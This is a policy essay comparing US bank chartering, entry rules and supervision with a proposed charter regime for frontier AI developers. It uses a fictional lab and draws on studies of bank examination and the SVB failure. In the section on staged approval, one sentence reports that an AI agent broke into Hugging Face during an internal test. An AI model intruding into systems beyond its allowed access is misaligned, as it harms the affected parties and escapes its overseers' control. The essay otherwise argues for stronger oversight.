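Rolnick and Weber's 1983 study of 709 free banks in New York, Wisconsin, Indiana and Minnesota found that 339 had closed. It counted a bank as a failure only if it closed and paid its noteholders less than face value. Redemption records survived for 678 of the banks, and 104 of those, or 15%, had failed. The study used state auditors' reports to test historians' long-held view that free banking was a disaster of fraud and "wildcat" banks, which supposedly opened in remote places so that nobody could find them to redeem a note.

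| State | Free banks | Share that failed | Loss per dollar of a failed bank's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 449 | 8% | 26 cents |
| Wisconsin | 140 | 26% | 24 cents |
| Indiana | 104 | 31% | 11 to 15 cents |
| Minnesota | 16 | 56% | 71 cents |

Rolnick and Weber put total losses in the four states at about $1.6 million over the whole period, with a range of $1.4 million to $2.1 million. New York's free banks alone had $35 million of notes in circulation in 1862. The estimate supports their claim that historians had exaggerated the damage, but it leaves out depositors' losses, which the records don't show. It also leaves out Michigan, and adding Dwyer's figure for that state would raise the total by three-quarters.

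New York also lowers the average failure rate. In the other three states, 70 of the 233 banks with records (30%) failed. *Free Bank Failures* (Jaremski 2010) used balance sheets for almost every American bank of the period and also found that almost 30% of 872 free banks could not repay their noteholders in full. Its wider coverage probably explains most of the difference from the earlier 15%. Rolnick and Weber had not included Illinois, for example, where the number of free banks fell from 95 in October 1860 to 17 in April 1862. Most of the banks that closed there in that period failed.

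Fraud explains few of these failures outside Michigan. Rolnick and Weber's *A New Explanation for Free Bank Failures* (1982) found that most of the failures happened when bond prices were falling. Many banks in Illinois and Wisconsin had deposited southern states' bonds as security, and these lost much of their value as the Civil War began. In Indiana the trouble started in 1854, when Ohio banned the use of small notes from other states. People in Ohio sent their Indiana notes back to be redeemed, and the price of Indiana's own bonds, which made up about two-thirds of its banks' security, fell by about 10% in two months.

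Jaremski concludes that the underlying fault was backing notes with bonds. The laws pushed banks into holding the same few assets, so a fall in the price of those assets could ruin many banks at once. New York's 1840 correction, which other states copied, may have made this worse. Under it, a bond trading above face value could support notes only up to face value, so banks earned more by buying cheaper bonds. Dwyer suggests that this is why banks in Illinois and Wisconsin held so many southern bonds. But the banks' owners still had choices within the rules, and *Bank failures in banking panics* shows that banks with riskier holdings before a panic were more likely to fail during it.

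### The National Bank Act and the tax on state notes

Congress copied free banking's open entry in 1863 but replaced state bonds with federal ones, partly to create buyers for the bonds that were paying for the Civil War. It passed a fuller version, the National Bank Act, in June 1864. Five or more people could form a national bank if they raised the minimum capital and deposited federal bonds with the Treasury, which gave them notes of a standard design in return. A bank could issue notes worth up to 90% of its bonds. If it failed, the Treasury would redeem its notes in full, so noteholders no longer depended on the sale of the bonds.

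The Act also put a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, in charge of the system. He could send examiners to inspect a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. When founders applied to open a bank, however, he mostly checked whether they had met the Act's terms. He could refuse a certificate if he suspected they had formed the bank for some purpose other than lawful banking, but the law gave him no general duty to judge their business plan or whether the town needed a bank.

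The minimum capital for a national bank was $50,000 in places with up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in larger towns and $200,000 in cities of more than 50,000. These sums did not rise with the bank's assets, so a bank that had raised its $50,000 could take in as many deposits as people would trust it with. The minimum therefore limited who could open a bank but did little to limit the bank's later risks. It also protected existing banks. In 1876 the Comptroller, John Jay Knox, argued against lowering it because small new banks in large cities would take business from the others and make them all less profitable.

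The new charter attracted fewer banks than Congress had hoped. About 500 national banks were open in the autumn of 1864, while most state banks kept their existing charters and went on issuing their own notes. In March 1865 Congress passed a 10% tax on state bank notes, to take effect the following year, which made issuing them unprofitable. By the autumn of 1865 there were about 1,500 national banks, many of them former state banks. Some would probably have converted anyway, but the speed of the change suggests that the tax influenced banks more than the charter's attractions did. The tax did not apply to deposits, though, and as customers came to pay by cheque, new state banks could operate without issuing notes. State banks outnumbered national ones again in the 1890s.

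### What a higher barrier to entry did

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) uses the population thresholds as a natural experiment. The capital needed to open a national bank doubled when a census showed that a town had passed 6,000 people, and towns just above and just below that number were alike in most other ways. Comparing towns that have many banks with towns that have few would reveal little about the effects of competition, because a prosperous town attracts banks and also borrows more.

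Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 people in the 1870 census and 7,094 in the 1880 census. Founders of a new national bank there needed $50,000 in capital before the 1880 census and $100,000 after it, while existing banks could keep the capital they had. Any change in the existing banks' behaviour must therefore have come from the weaker threat of new rivals. Carlson and colleagues applied this comparison to about 1,700 towns, using the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890 and the balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904. The minimum was high enough to matter, since more than two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the capital the law required.

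Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, give the figures from the study's 2022 published version. Over the next ten years, towns that had crossed the threshold gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks on average, or about one fewer for every four or five towns. This was a large effect because most of these towns had only one or two national banks. Lending by the existing banks grew 12 to 15 percentage points more slowly, and their failure rate was about 8 percentage points lower.

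Existing banks lent less even in towns where the number of banks did not change, and the slowdown began as soon as the census came out. Carlson and colleagues infer that banks had been lending freely to discourage newcomers and cut back once a newcomer needed twice as much money to open. Less competition also makes a bank's charter more valuable, which discourages gambling. The towns' banks were safer, but the towns grew more slowly, with lower farm output per person and less manufacturing investment.

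The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. A 2019 draft estimated that the failure rate fell by 5 percentage points, though only 4% of the banks in the study failed. Both figures can be right only if banks just below the threshold failed unusually often, so the estimate may be too high. Calef and colleagues reproduced nearly all the published results, but several lost statistical significance after the team dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end of the data.

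### When officials gained discretion

The Comptroller's control over entry grew gradually, and the Banking Act of 1935 required the Comptroller to judge each applicant. Thousands of banks had failed in the 1920s and early 1930s, and many people blamed the failures on how easy it was to open a bank. The federal government had also begun to insure deposits, so a badly run new bank now put the insurance fund at risk.

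The 1935 Act required the FDIC to consider a new bank's capital, earnings prospects and management, and the needs of its community, before insuring it. For a national bank, the Comptroller had to certify that he had considered the same factors.

Changes in how banks raised money also help explain why a fixed list of terms no longer seemed enough. Banks had backed their notes with bonds that a Treasury clerk could value, but by 1935 they got most of their money from deposits and used it largely to make loans. Officials could not value loans that a new bank had not yet made, so they had to judge the people who would make them.

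### The AI charter framework against the three methods

| Method | Who decides | What applicants must show | How long permission lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special act | Legislature | Whatever legislators ask for | Varies; twenty years for the First and Second Banks |
| Free banking | Nobody, if the founders meet the terms | Minimum capital and acceptable bonds | While the bank redeems its notes |
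| National Bank Act, 1864 | Comptroller, with little discretion | Minimum capital and federal bonds | Twenty years |
| National bank today | OCC, with wide discretion | Capital, able managers and a sound plan | No fixed end |
| AI framework, companies worth $1 billion or more | Congress | The charter's terms | Ten years |
| AI framework, smaller companies | National AI Charter Authority | The charter's terms | Ten years |

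Only the smaller AI companies would face something like modern bank chartering, in which a specialist agency applies standards that Congress has already set. The framework has no equivalent of free banking, and it would be hard to design one. Free banking required banks to deposit assets that officials could value and sell to repay the people a bank had harmed, and AI developers have no obvious asset of that kind to deposit.

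The ten-year limit has some precedent in banking. The Act of 1864 gave national banks a life of twenty years, and Congress made their charters permanent only in 1927. When the first charters were about to expire, Congress passed a general law in 1882 that let the Comptroller extend a bank's charter after a special examination of its condition. A solvent, well-run bank could expect to continue. If Congress also decided renewals for the largest AI companies, the outcome would depend on who held office at the time, as it did for the Second Bank.

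If Congress votes on charters, elected members can consider whether a company has become too powerful, which a safety agency might think outside its job. A developer would also find it harder to win over a majority of both chambers than a few officials. But a charter that expires unless Congress acts would let a small group of legislators close a company by delaying a bill. Members could demand favours in return for their votes, and a company with a good safety record could lose its charter for reasons unrelated to safety.

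The study of national banks gives some support to restricting entry, since banks that faced less competition took fewer risks, but it is weak evidence for AI. Most of the towns had one or two banks that lent to local farmers and businesses, while frontier developers compete worldwide, including with foreign companies that might not need an American charter. A minimum capital requirement like the one in 1864 would also do little to keep out new frontier developers, because training a frontier model already costs far more than Congress would be likely to require.

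Congress would also have to decide what happens when a company outgrows its category. A national bank founded in a town of 5,000 could keep its original capital after the town passed 6,000, because the threshold applied only at founding. An AI company might be worth $200 million when the Authority chartered it and $5 billion three years later. If the $1 billion line applied only at entry, founders could avoid a vote in Congress by applying early. If it applied continuously, a company could be forced to seek that vote partway through its charter because its value had risen.

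## Entry standards: what the OCC asks of a new bank and what an AI developer could show

The Comptroller of 1864 mostly checked whether a bank's founders had met fixed terms, but today's OCC also judges the founders and their plan. Its rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Rules, Policies, and Procedures for Corporate Activities*, and *Charters* (2021), the OCC's booklet for applicants, explains how officials apply them. Preliminary approval lets the founders organise the bank, and final approval then gives them the charter and lets the bank open.

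### From the first meeting to preliminary approval

At least five people must apply together, and they normally become the bank's first directors. They usually have to meet OCC officials before they file. For that meeting they prepare a description of the bank, their biographies, the amount of capital they plan to raise, and a summary of any deals between the bank and its insiders, such as a lease on a building that a founder owns. The OCC won't accept an application that doesn't name a chief executive.

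The business plan must cover at least three years, or longer if the bank needs more time to earn stable profits. It includes forecasts of the bank's balance sheet and income. It also explains what the managers would do if deposits, interest rates or costs differed greatly from the forecasts, and where they would find more capital. Every founder, director, senior executive and holder of 10% or more of the voting shares normally submits fingerprints and a personal and financial history. The founders certify that the application contains no material falsehoods or omissions, and anyone responsible for one can face criminal penalties.

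The founders then announce the application in a local newspaper, and the public generally has 30 days to comment. Examiners check the insiders' backgrounds and usually carry out a field investigation, in which they interview the founders and main shareholders, test the forecasts and sometimes talk to community groups and rival banks. The OCC tries to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application.

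According to the Code of Federal Regulations, officials consider whether:

- the founders know banking law;
- the managers and directors have relevant ability and experience;
- the capital is enough for the planned business;
- the bank can reasonably expect to make a lasting profit;
- its managers will run it safely and soundly;
- its name misrepresents what it does.

If the bank will have insured deposits, officials also look at how it plans to meet its community's need for credit and may consider the risk to the insurance fund.

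The OCC has no formula for combining these factors. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another, but some faults count against several factors at once. A founder who forecasts unrealistic earnings has probably also underestimated how much capital the bank needs, and has given officials a reason to doubt the founder's judgement. The plan must be stronger where the local economy is weak or competition is intense. The OCC has to explain a refusal in writing, and the founders can appeal. The OCC can also cancel an approval, even after the bank has opened, if it finds a material misrepresentation in the application.

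### From preliminary approval to opening

After preliminary approval, the founders have 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open. If they miss either deadline, the approval normally expires and they must return their investors' money. The OCC treats a failure to raise the capital as a sign that the market doesn't support the bank. Meanwhile, the founders hire staff, write policies and test the computer systems, and they bear the costs if the bank never opens.

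Examiners visit at least two weeks before the planned opening to check that the bank is ready. They can delay the opening if, for example, the systems don't work or the managers haven't dealt with a serious risk. The bank may not do any banking until the OCC grants final approval.

A new bank then spends about three years under extra conditions. It must keep a tier 1 leverage ratio (roughly, core capital divided by total assets) of at least 8%, so a bank with $500 million of assets would need at least $40 million of core capital. The OCC can demand more capital from a bank with an untested strategy. For at least the first two years, the OCC can also block the appointment of any director or senior executive.

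The bank also needs the OCC's written agreement before it departs significantly from its business plan. If the OCC approved a bank to lend to small firms, for example, the bank would have to ask before it moved into financing large property developments. A new product, a new market or a shift to less stable funding can also be a significant departure. Poor profits alone are not, and rapid growth may not be if the bank is still following its approved strategy. A bank that goes ahead without permission can face a fine or another enforcement action.

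### How new banks fare

The OCC imposes these conditions because new banks are more likely than established ones to fail or run into serious trouble in a downturn. FDIC economists found that banks opened between 2000 and 2008 failed at more than twice the rate of small established banks. Many failed after their third year, when the extra supervision had ended. In 2009 the FDIC extended the period of extra supervision from three years to seven for the new banks it oversaw, and in 2016 it returned to three.

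Those banks had all passed an official review before they opened, so the review didn't make them as safe as older banks, though it may have kept out worse ones. Nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have done, so the failure rate alone can't show how well officials choose among applicants.

### The charter wave of 2025 and the trust bank dispute

Before the 2008 crisis, more than a hundred new banks, state and national, opened in a typical year. In most years after 2010, only a handful did. Stricter regulators were one reason, but low interest rates had also made ordinary lending less profitable, so fewer people wanted to start a bank.

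Applications to the OCC picked up in 2025. In October it gave preliminary approval to Erebor, a bank for technology companies. Erebor's founders include Palmer Luckey, who also founded the weapons maker Anduril. On one day in December the OCC conditionally approved five national trust banks. The cryptocurrency companies Circle and Ripple were setting up new banks, while BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos were converting state-chartered trust companies.

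A trust company looks after assets for other people, such as a pension fund's shares or a customer's digital coins. National trust banks generally take no deposits and need no FDIC insurance. Other special-purpose national banks must take deposits, pay cheques or make loans, but a trust bank doesn't have to do any of these. A company that owns a trust bank and no other bank usually falls outside the Bank Holding Company Act, the law under which the Federal Reserve supervises banks' parent companies and limits their other businesses.

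Trade groups for existing banks objected that the newcomers would gain the prestige of a national charter without the full duties of a bank. The treatment of the parent company is a stronger ground for this complaint than the lack of insurance, because a trust bank with no insured deposits puts no insured money at risk. The OCC examines the trust bank, but the Federal Reserve may have no authority over a parent whose failure could damage the bank. The OCC can reduce that risk by making the parent promise to supply capital and cash when the bank needs them, though the promise helps little if the parent is itself in trouble.

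### A fictional AI laboratory applies

Suppose five founders want a charter for Calder AI, a fictional laboratory that has not yet trained a model. Investors have committed $2 billion. The founders plan to spend $700 million in the first year and $1.3 billion in the second. The first-year budget includes $150 million for computing power for their first large training run. An AI chartering authority asks them for roughly what the OCC would ask of a new bank.

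| Subject | What Calder could prove | What it could only promise |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Who holds 10% or more, and where their money came from | That the owners won't press for a hasty release |
| Managers | Their careers, qualifications and any past misconduct | That they would delay a profitable model after a bad test result |
| Funds | Money in the bank and signed contracts for chips | That investors will keep paying if the first model disappoints |
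| Security | Working access controls, staff vetting and the results of trial break-ins | That the defences would stop a skilled foreign intelligence service |
| Testing | Written methods, qualified staff and a named person who can stop a release | That the tests would reveal every serious danger |
| The model | Its planned size, training data and purpose | What it will be able to do, and how it will behave |

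A new bank also makes promises, since it hasn't made any loans yet. But officials have seen thousands of banks make similar loans, so they can tell when a forecast of losses is too low. The authority would have far fewer frontier models to compare with Calder's, and the new model might do things that none of the others could. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, and that some may be impossible to determine definitively until training ends, or even afterwards.

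The threat of punishment for false statements would help only with the middle column of the table. The authority could cancel Calder's charter for hiding a failed break-in test, as the OCC can cancel a bank's, but it would have no lie to punish if Calder honestly predicted that its model would be poor at cyberattacks and the model turned out to be excellent at them.

The question about profit would also need to change. The OCC asks it because a bank that keeps losing money uses up the capital that protects depositors. Investors in a frontier developer may accept years of losses, so an authority that insisted on early profits would turn away companies that could pay their bills. It would learn more by asking whether Calder could keep paying for security and testing if its next funding round failed.

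The OCC's two stages would be more useful. The authority could give Calder preliminary approval to hire staff and build a secure data centre, then inspect both before training began. It would need to inspect again once the model was ready, before Calder's own staff used it for real work. A single inspection just before public release, the closest match to a bank's pre-opening examination, could come too late. In 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

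The rule on changes of plan would also need adapting. A bank usually deviates significantly from its plan because its managers decide to, for example by entering a new line of lending. Calder's managers might follow their plan exactly and still end up with a model that could find and exploit software flaws, a capability the plan did not cover. An AI version of the rule would therefore have to cover unexpected test results as well as business decisions. It would also have to apply for longer than three years, because each new generation of models could raise the same problem.

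### Developers already in business

Existing developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would resemble the three state trust companies that converted to national charters, since they already have customers and staff. These developers could show the authority much more than Calder could. Officials could study the models a company had already built, its past security failures and how quickly it fixed them. They could also compare the company's predictions about a model with what happened after release.

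A law would have to set a deadline for developers already operating to apply, and let them continue in the meantime. Each would need to list its models, including those it uses only internally, and report past incidents. It would also need to file a plan for the next few years, so that officials could measure later changes against it. The authority could not reverse some past decisions, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model), because people around the world may already have copies.

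The authority would find it much harder to refuse a company whose models run inside hospitals and government departments than to refuse Calder, because refusal would disrupt all those institutions. If it turned Calder down, the investors would get back whatever the company hadn't spent and no customer would notice. Officials would be tempted to approve the largest developers whatever the evidence, even though those companies' failures could do the most damage. Conditional approval could help by letting a large developer continue but forbidding it to start a bigger training run until it had fixed a security weakness.

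### Which companies should apply

Any company, however small, needs a bank charter to take deposits. AI has no equally clear dividing line, since millions of people build or adjust models and only a few work at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law for frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. They take no position on whether those companies should need a charter, but they list possible duties ranging from publishing information to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants.

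Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly criticize deciding which models to regulate by the amount of computing used to train them. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power after the user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

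Training computation is also hard to count. Developers now use models to generate training data, and a lawmaker would have to decide whether the computing behind that data counts. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so the lawmaker would also have to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. Each answer would give companies a way to stay just under the threshold. A law that covered only models with proven dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid it by not testing for them.

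Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models. One is a skilled autonomous agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each might pass its own test, even though using them together would be dangerous. An inspector who looked at the whole company would be more likely to notice these dangers.

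They compare this with the difference between banks and drug makers. Once a drug has left the factory, the maker's later mistakes rarely make that batch more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A bank's failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and AI models are more like that product when developers keep changing them and running them on their own computers. The comparison fits less well for a model whose weights the developer has published, since the developer no longer controls what happens to it.

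Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also suggest counting only spending on computing, or combining a spending test with a test of the models. Another option would cover a whole company once it had trained one model that used 10²⁶ operations or cost $100 million in computing.

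Calder planned to spend $700 million in its first year, so under the $1 billion test it would not need a charter that year and would have trained its first model before officials saw an application. Under the $100 million test, it would need a charter only after finishing its $150 million training run. Both tests work for duties that begin when a company becomes large, such as publishing a safety plan. But a charter meant to come before the risky activity would need to cover companies that *plan* a large training run, and officials would have to find out about those plans.

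A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, including in banking, and that so few companies work at the frontier that it would be obvious. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies. This is a good answer for large companies that split up their research to avoid the test, but it doesn't address laboratories that really are small.

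Ball and Ramakrishnan take that second problem more seriously. If dangerous abilities became cheap, companies well behind the frontier could build models that helped people make biological weapons, and a $1 billion test would not cover any of them. They say they have no very good answer. They favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, because strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They still think the largest developers would need separate oversight, since the most advanced models would bring new risks. A charter for large developers would therefore do little about cheap dangerous models, and its supporters would need to propose another way to address them.

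### What a charter would cost new competitors

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold would leave small companies alone, reduce the pressure towards a market with only a few firms, and save officials' limited time for the companies that matter most. Jayapal's framework would require even an AI start-up with ten employees to get a charter.

A high threshold also creates a problem for companies approaching it. If compliance costs a developer $30 million a year, that is 3% of a $1 billion research budget but 0.15% of a $20 billion one. A company spending $950 million might stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger developer that already has a charter. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by adding duties in steps, as the FRONTIER Act does.

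Delay could cost an applicant more than the paperwork. If Calder had already rented chips for $25 million a month, leaving them idle during a 120-day review would cost it about $100 million, while its established rivals kept training under their temporary permission. Bank chartering rules also favor established firms. When a holding company whose main bank is in good condition sponsors a new full-service bank, the OCC's preliminary approval can become automatic after as little as 45 days. This shortcut makes sense for banks because officials already know the sponsor, but in AI it would let a new Google subsidiary start months before Calder.

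An AI law should also avoid the test Congress set for federal savings associations, which specialise in home loans. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the OCC to consider whether a community needs a new association and whether it would unduly injure well-run local competitors. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could oppose Calder's application because Calder might take its customers. The authority could still accept comments from rivals, who may know about a security problem, but it would have to ignore complaints about lost business.

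## Bank examination and the evidence on whether it works

After a national bank opens, examiners can compare what its founders promised with what it does, and they keep checking for as long as it exists. Research suggests that this makes banks safer on the whole. But examiners can overlook a fatal weakness, or find it and not act in time. Both happened at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023.

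### What examiners do

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for a smaller bank in good condition. The FDIC supervised 1,978 small banks in March 2026, which it estimates means between 1,319 and 1,978 examinations a year (Federal Register, 2026). Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks.

Before a visit, examiners ask the bank for records such as loan lists, board minutes and internal audit reports. At the bank they read a sample of loan files, check whether borrowers can repay and question the staff. Suppose a bank reports that its loans to property developers are sound, but the files show that it last valued many of the buildings five years ago. The examiners can tell it to get new valuations and recognise any losses, which would reduce its reported profit and capital. They discuss their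 findings with the managers and then send a written report to the directors.

Each of the largest banks has its own team of supervisors, who watch it all year. The team meets the bank's managers often and reviews one subject at a time, such as how the bank would cope with heavy withdrawals. Agencies also run "horizontal" reviews, in which examiners compare the same practice at several banks.

Examiners can ask for almost any record. This authority is called visitorial power, an old term for a government's right to inspect a corporation it has created. By an act of Congress, a bank can give examiners confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others.

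After an examination, supervisors rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each part of CAMELS, including liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk (how much it would lose if interest rates or prices moved). They also give an overall rating, which is a judgement rather than an average, so a bank with sound loans but reckless managers can do badly overall. A poor rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and requires it to get approval before changing its directors or senior executives. Since 1999, a company that owns both a bank and an investment bank has also needed an overall rating of 1 or 2 for its bank. The Federal Reserve rates the largest parent companies under a separate system.

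If examiners find a problem that the bank must fix, they write it up as a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). The OCC was already telling its examiners in 1951 that the section for these matters was one of the most important in their report. An MRA carries no immediate penalty, but if the bank doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can lower its rating or move towards a formal order.

A bank generally may not publish its rating or examination report, and the agencies don't publish them either. A leaked rating of 4 could start a run, and managers may speak more openly when they know investors won't hear them. But secrecy also protects the examiners. Tarullo points out that a bank that thinks its examiners are too harsh can complain to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, while outsiders don't know when examiners have been too lenient. The public usually learns what the examiners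 did only after a bank fails. Since 1991 an agency's inspector general has had to investigate any failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, currently defined as more than $50 million.

### Studies of examination

Secrecy also limits research. Most researchers who have studied large samples of banks work with a federal banking agency, which lets them see some confidential ratings. Examiners spend the most time on troubled banks, so a simple comparison would show that heavily examined banks fail more often. The better studies use differences in supervision that the banks' own condition did not cause.

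*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, studies how thrifts (savings associations) behaved after an office move reduced their supervision. In 1983 the federal office that supervised thrifts in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went with it, and the number of examinations fell by about a third the next year. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the thrifts in this district with others that had not lost their examiners, and found that the thrifts with less supervision took more risk.

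This is good evidence that examination restrained those thrifts, because the office did not move in response to anything they had done. It is weaker evidence about other lenders, because many thrifts in the early 1980s had almost no capital left, so their owners had little to lose by gambling and examiners were unusually tempted to hold back. The study also can't show what would happen if an agency doubled the number of examiners at a healthy bank. Texas had its own property boom, and comparing it with other states can't entirely remove the boom's influence.

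*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) examines how extra attention from supervisors affects banks. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its records of working hours show that supervisors spend more time on the largest companies in each district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A company with $20 billion of assets might be among the largest in one district but not in another. The paper matches companies near the top of their district with similar companies that ranked lower in other districts. Those that got more attention held safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

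Unlike the Texas study, this one covers ordinary companies in normal times, and it suggests that more supervision can reduce risk without an obvious cost to the bank. But supervisors didn't assign their attention at random, and a district's leading bank may also get more scrutiny from journalists, local politicians and its own directors, any of which could make it more cautious. Every company in the sample had some supervision, so the study measures the effect of more hours and doesn't show what would happen with none.

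*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses the fixed rotation between state and federal examiners to compare their ratings of the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits during the federal turns.

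The arrival of a federal examiner doesn't make a bank's loans worse, so the bank's rating must depend partly on who examines it, and banks seem to adjust their accounts to the examiner they expect. The rotation between federal and state examiners can't by itself show which were right. Agarwal and colleagues offer separate evidence that federal examiners were more accurate, since banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. This evidence is less secure because states differ in many other ways. For anyone designing a new supervisor, the finding is a warning that two agencies applying identical rules can reach different verdicts on the same firm.

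People often blame examiners' leniency on the hope of a job at a bank. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tested this by tracing careers through a large collection of published CVs. More regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The researchers conclude that banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of rules that have become harder to satisfy. But their data cover flows of workers in whole states, so they can't rule out that a particular examiner went easy on a particular bank. They also found that more regulators leave during booms, when banks tend to make the loans that later go bad.

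Strict supervision may also reduce lending less than bankers fear. João Granja and Christian Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator* (2024), found that thrifts lent more to small businesses after Congress abolished their lenient supervisor and they came under stricter agencies. Tarullo concludes that the research as a whole suggests supervision has made banking safer. He adds that the research does not settle whether supervision is strong enough to stop a serious weakness, like the one at Silicon Valley Bank, when a bank obeys all the rules.

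### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) quadrupled in size in a few years by taking deposits from technology companies and their investors. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% for the industry, so nearly all its depositors had a reason to run. The bank had put much of their money into government-backed bonds. These carried almost no risk of default, but they paid a fixed rate for years, and the price of such a bond falls when new bonds pay more. SVB's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so they lost roughly 6% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate by three-quarters of a point four times in 2022.

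The capital rules let a bank of SVB's size ignore these losses as long as it didn't sell the bonds. SVB reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. It had dropped its protection against rising interest rates and had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

The Federal Reserve supervised SVB and, after the bank failed, released many documents that would normally have stayed secret. The sequence of events below comes from its own inquiry, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), and from Tarullo's account of the case.

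| Date | What supervisors learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The bank had planned poorly for heavy withdrawals | Issued six findings, two of them urgent |
| May 2022 | Its directors, risk managers and internal auditors were not doing their jobs well | Issued three urgent findings |
| July 2022 | Its own stress test showed too few liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals | Took no action |
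| August 2022 | The parent company's governance and controls were deficient | Lowered its rating and began work on an informal agreement about liquidity |
| November 2022 | Its model of interest rate risk was unreliable | Issued a finding and planned to lower another rating |

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day. It still had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and supervisors had not finished the informal agreement they had worked on for more than seven months.

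The supervisors had concentrated on how SVB managed its risks and gave too little attention to how large the risks were. They saw that its liquidity planning was weak, but their records do not suggest that they understood how much a steep rise in interest rates would cost it. According to Tarullo, the Federal Reserve's inspector general thought they took comfort from the safety of government bonds without considering what the bonds would fetch in a forced sale. They also did not seem to recognise that customers from a single industry might all need their money at once.

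SVB's supervisors were also slow to act on the problems they found. In July 2022 they appear to have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was "operational" and not real. When SVB's models showed too much risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions and kept its bonds, and the supervisors did not respond forcefully. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It added that policy changes after 2018 had encouraged less assertive supervision, in which staff felt they needed more evidence before they acted. Tarullo says it is unclear from the public record how much of the delay came from patient examiners and how much from the senior officials who reviewed their recommendations.

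He also warns against judging all supervision by SVB. Reviewers of a failed bank already know the outcome, which makes reasonable decisions look foolish, and inspectors general don't write reports on the banks that examiners saved. Still, three of the country's 30 largest banks failed within two months, and supervisors had overlooked or tolerated serious weaknesses at more than one of them.

### Tarullo on supervision and the law

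Bank supervisors can privately tell a bank to change a practice that no rule forbids. Banks have argued that this conflicts with the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires an agency to publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments. Tarullo disagrees because Congress has repeatedly endorsed supervision. Congress let the agencies order banks to stop unsafe or unsound practices in 1966 and told them to set common standards for examinations in 1978. After the thrift failures of the 1980s, it let the agencies demand a plan from any bank that fell short of their guidance. So far, the courts have not significantly obstructed supervisors.

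Tarullo is more troubled that nobody has said what supervision is for. Before the 1980s, few detailed rules existed, and supervisors decided in practice how much risk banks could take. Capital and liquidity rules now set those limits, so it isn't clear what examiners should add. He proposes that they protect the level of safety the rules are meant to achieve. An early international capital rule, for example, required no capital against promises to lend that lasted up to a year, so banks made many promises that lasted just under a year. More recently, some banks have reportedly offered credit lines that are officially "uncommitted" while privately assuring customers that the money will be available. These lines don't appear in the figures banks report, so only someone inside the bank can discover them.

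The proposal also limits examiners. Tarullo says they should not use private advice to raise requirements that a public rule has already set, or insist on one way of managing a risk when the bank's own method works as well.

Tarullo doubts that examiners can do this job reliably, partly because they have few allies in good times. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on commercial property. In a 2026 study that Tarullo cites, Mehdi Beyhaghi and colleagues found from confidential records that examiners become more permissive when the economy expands and stricter after a period of stress.

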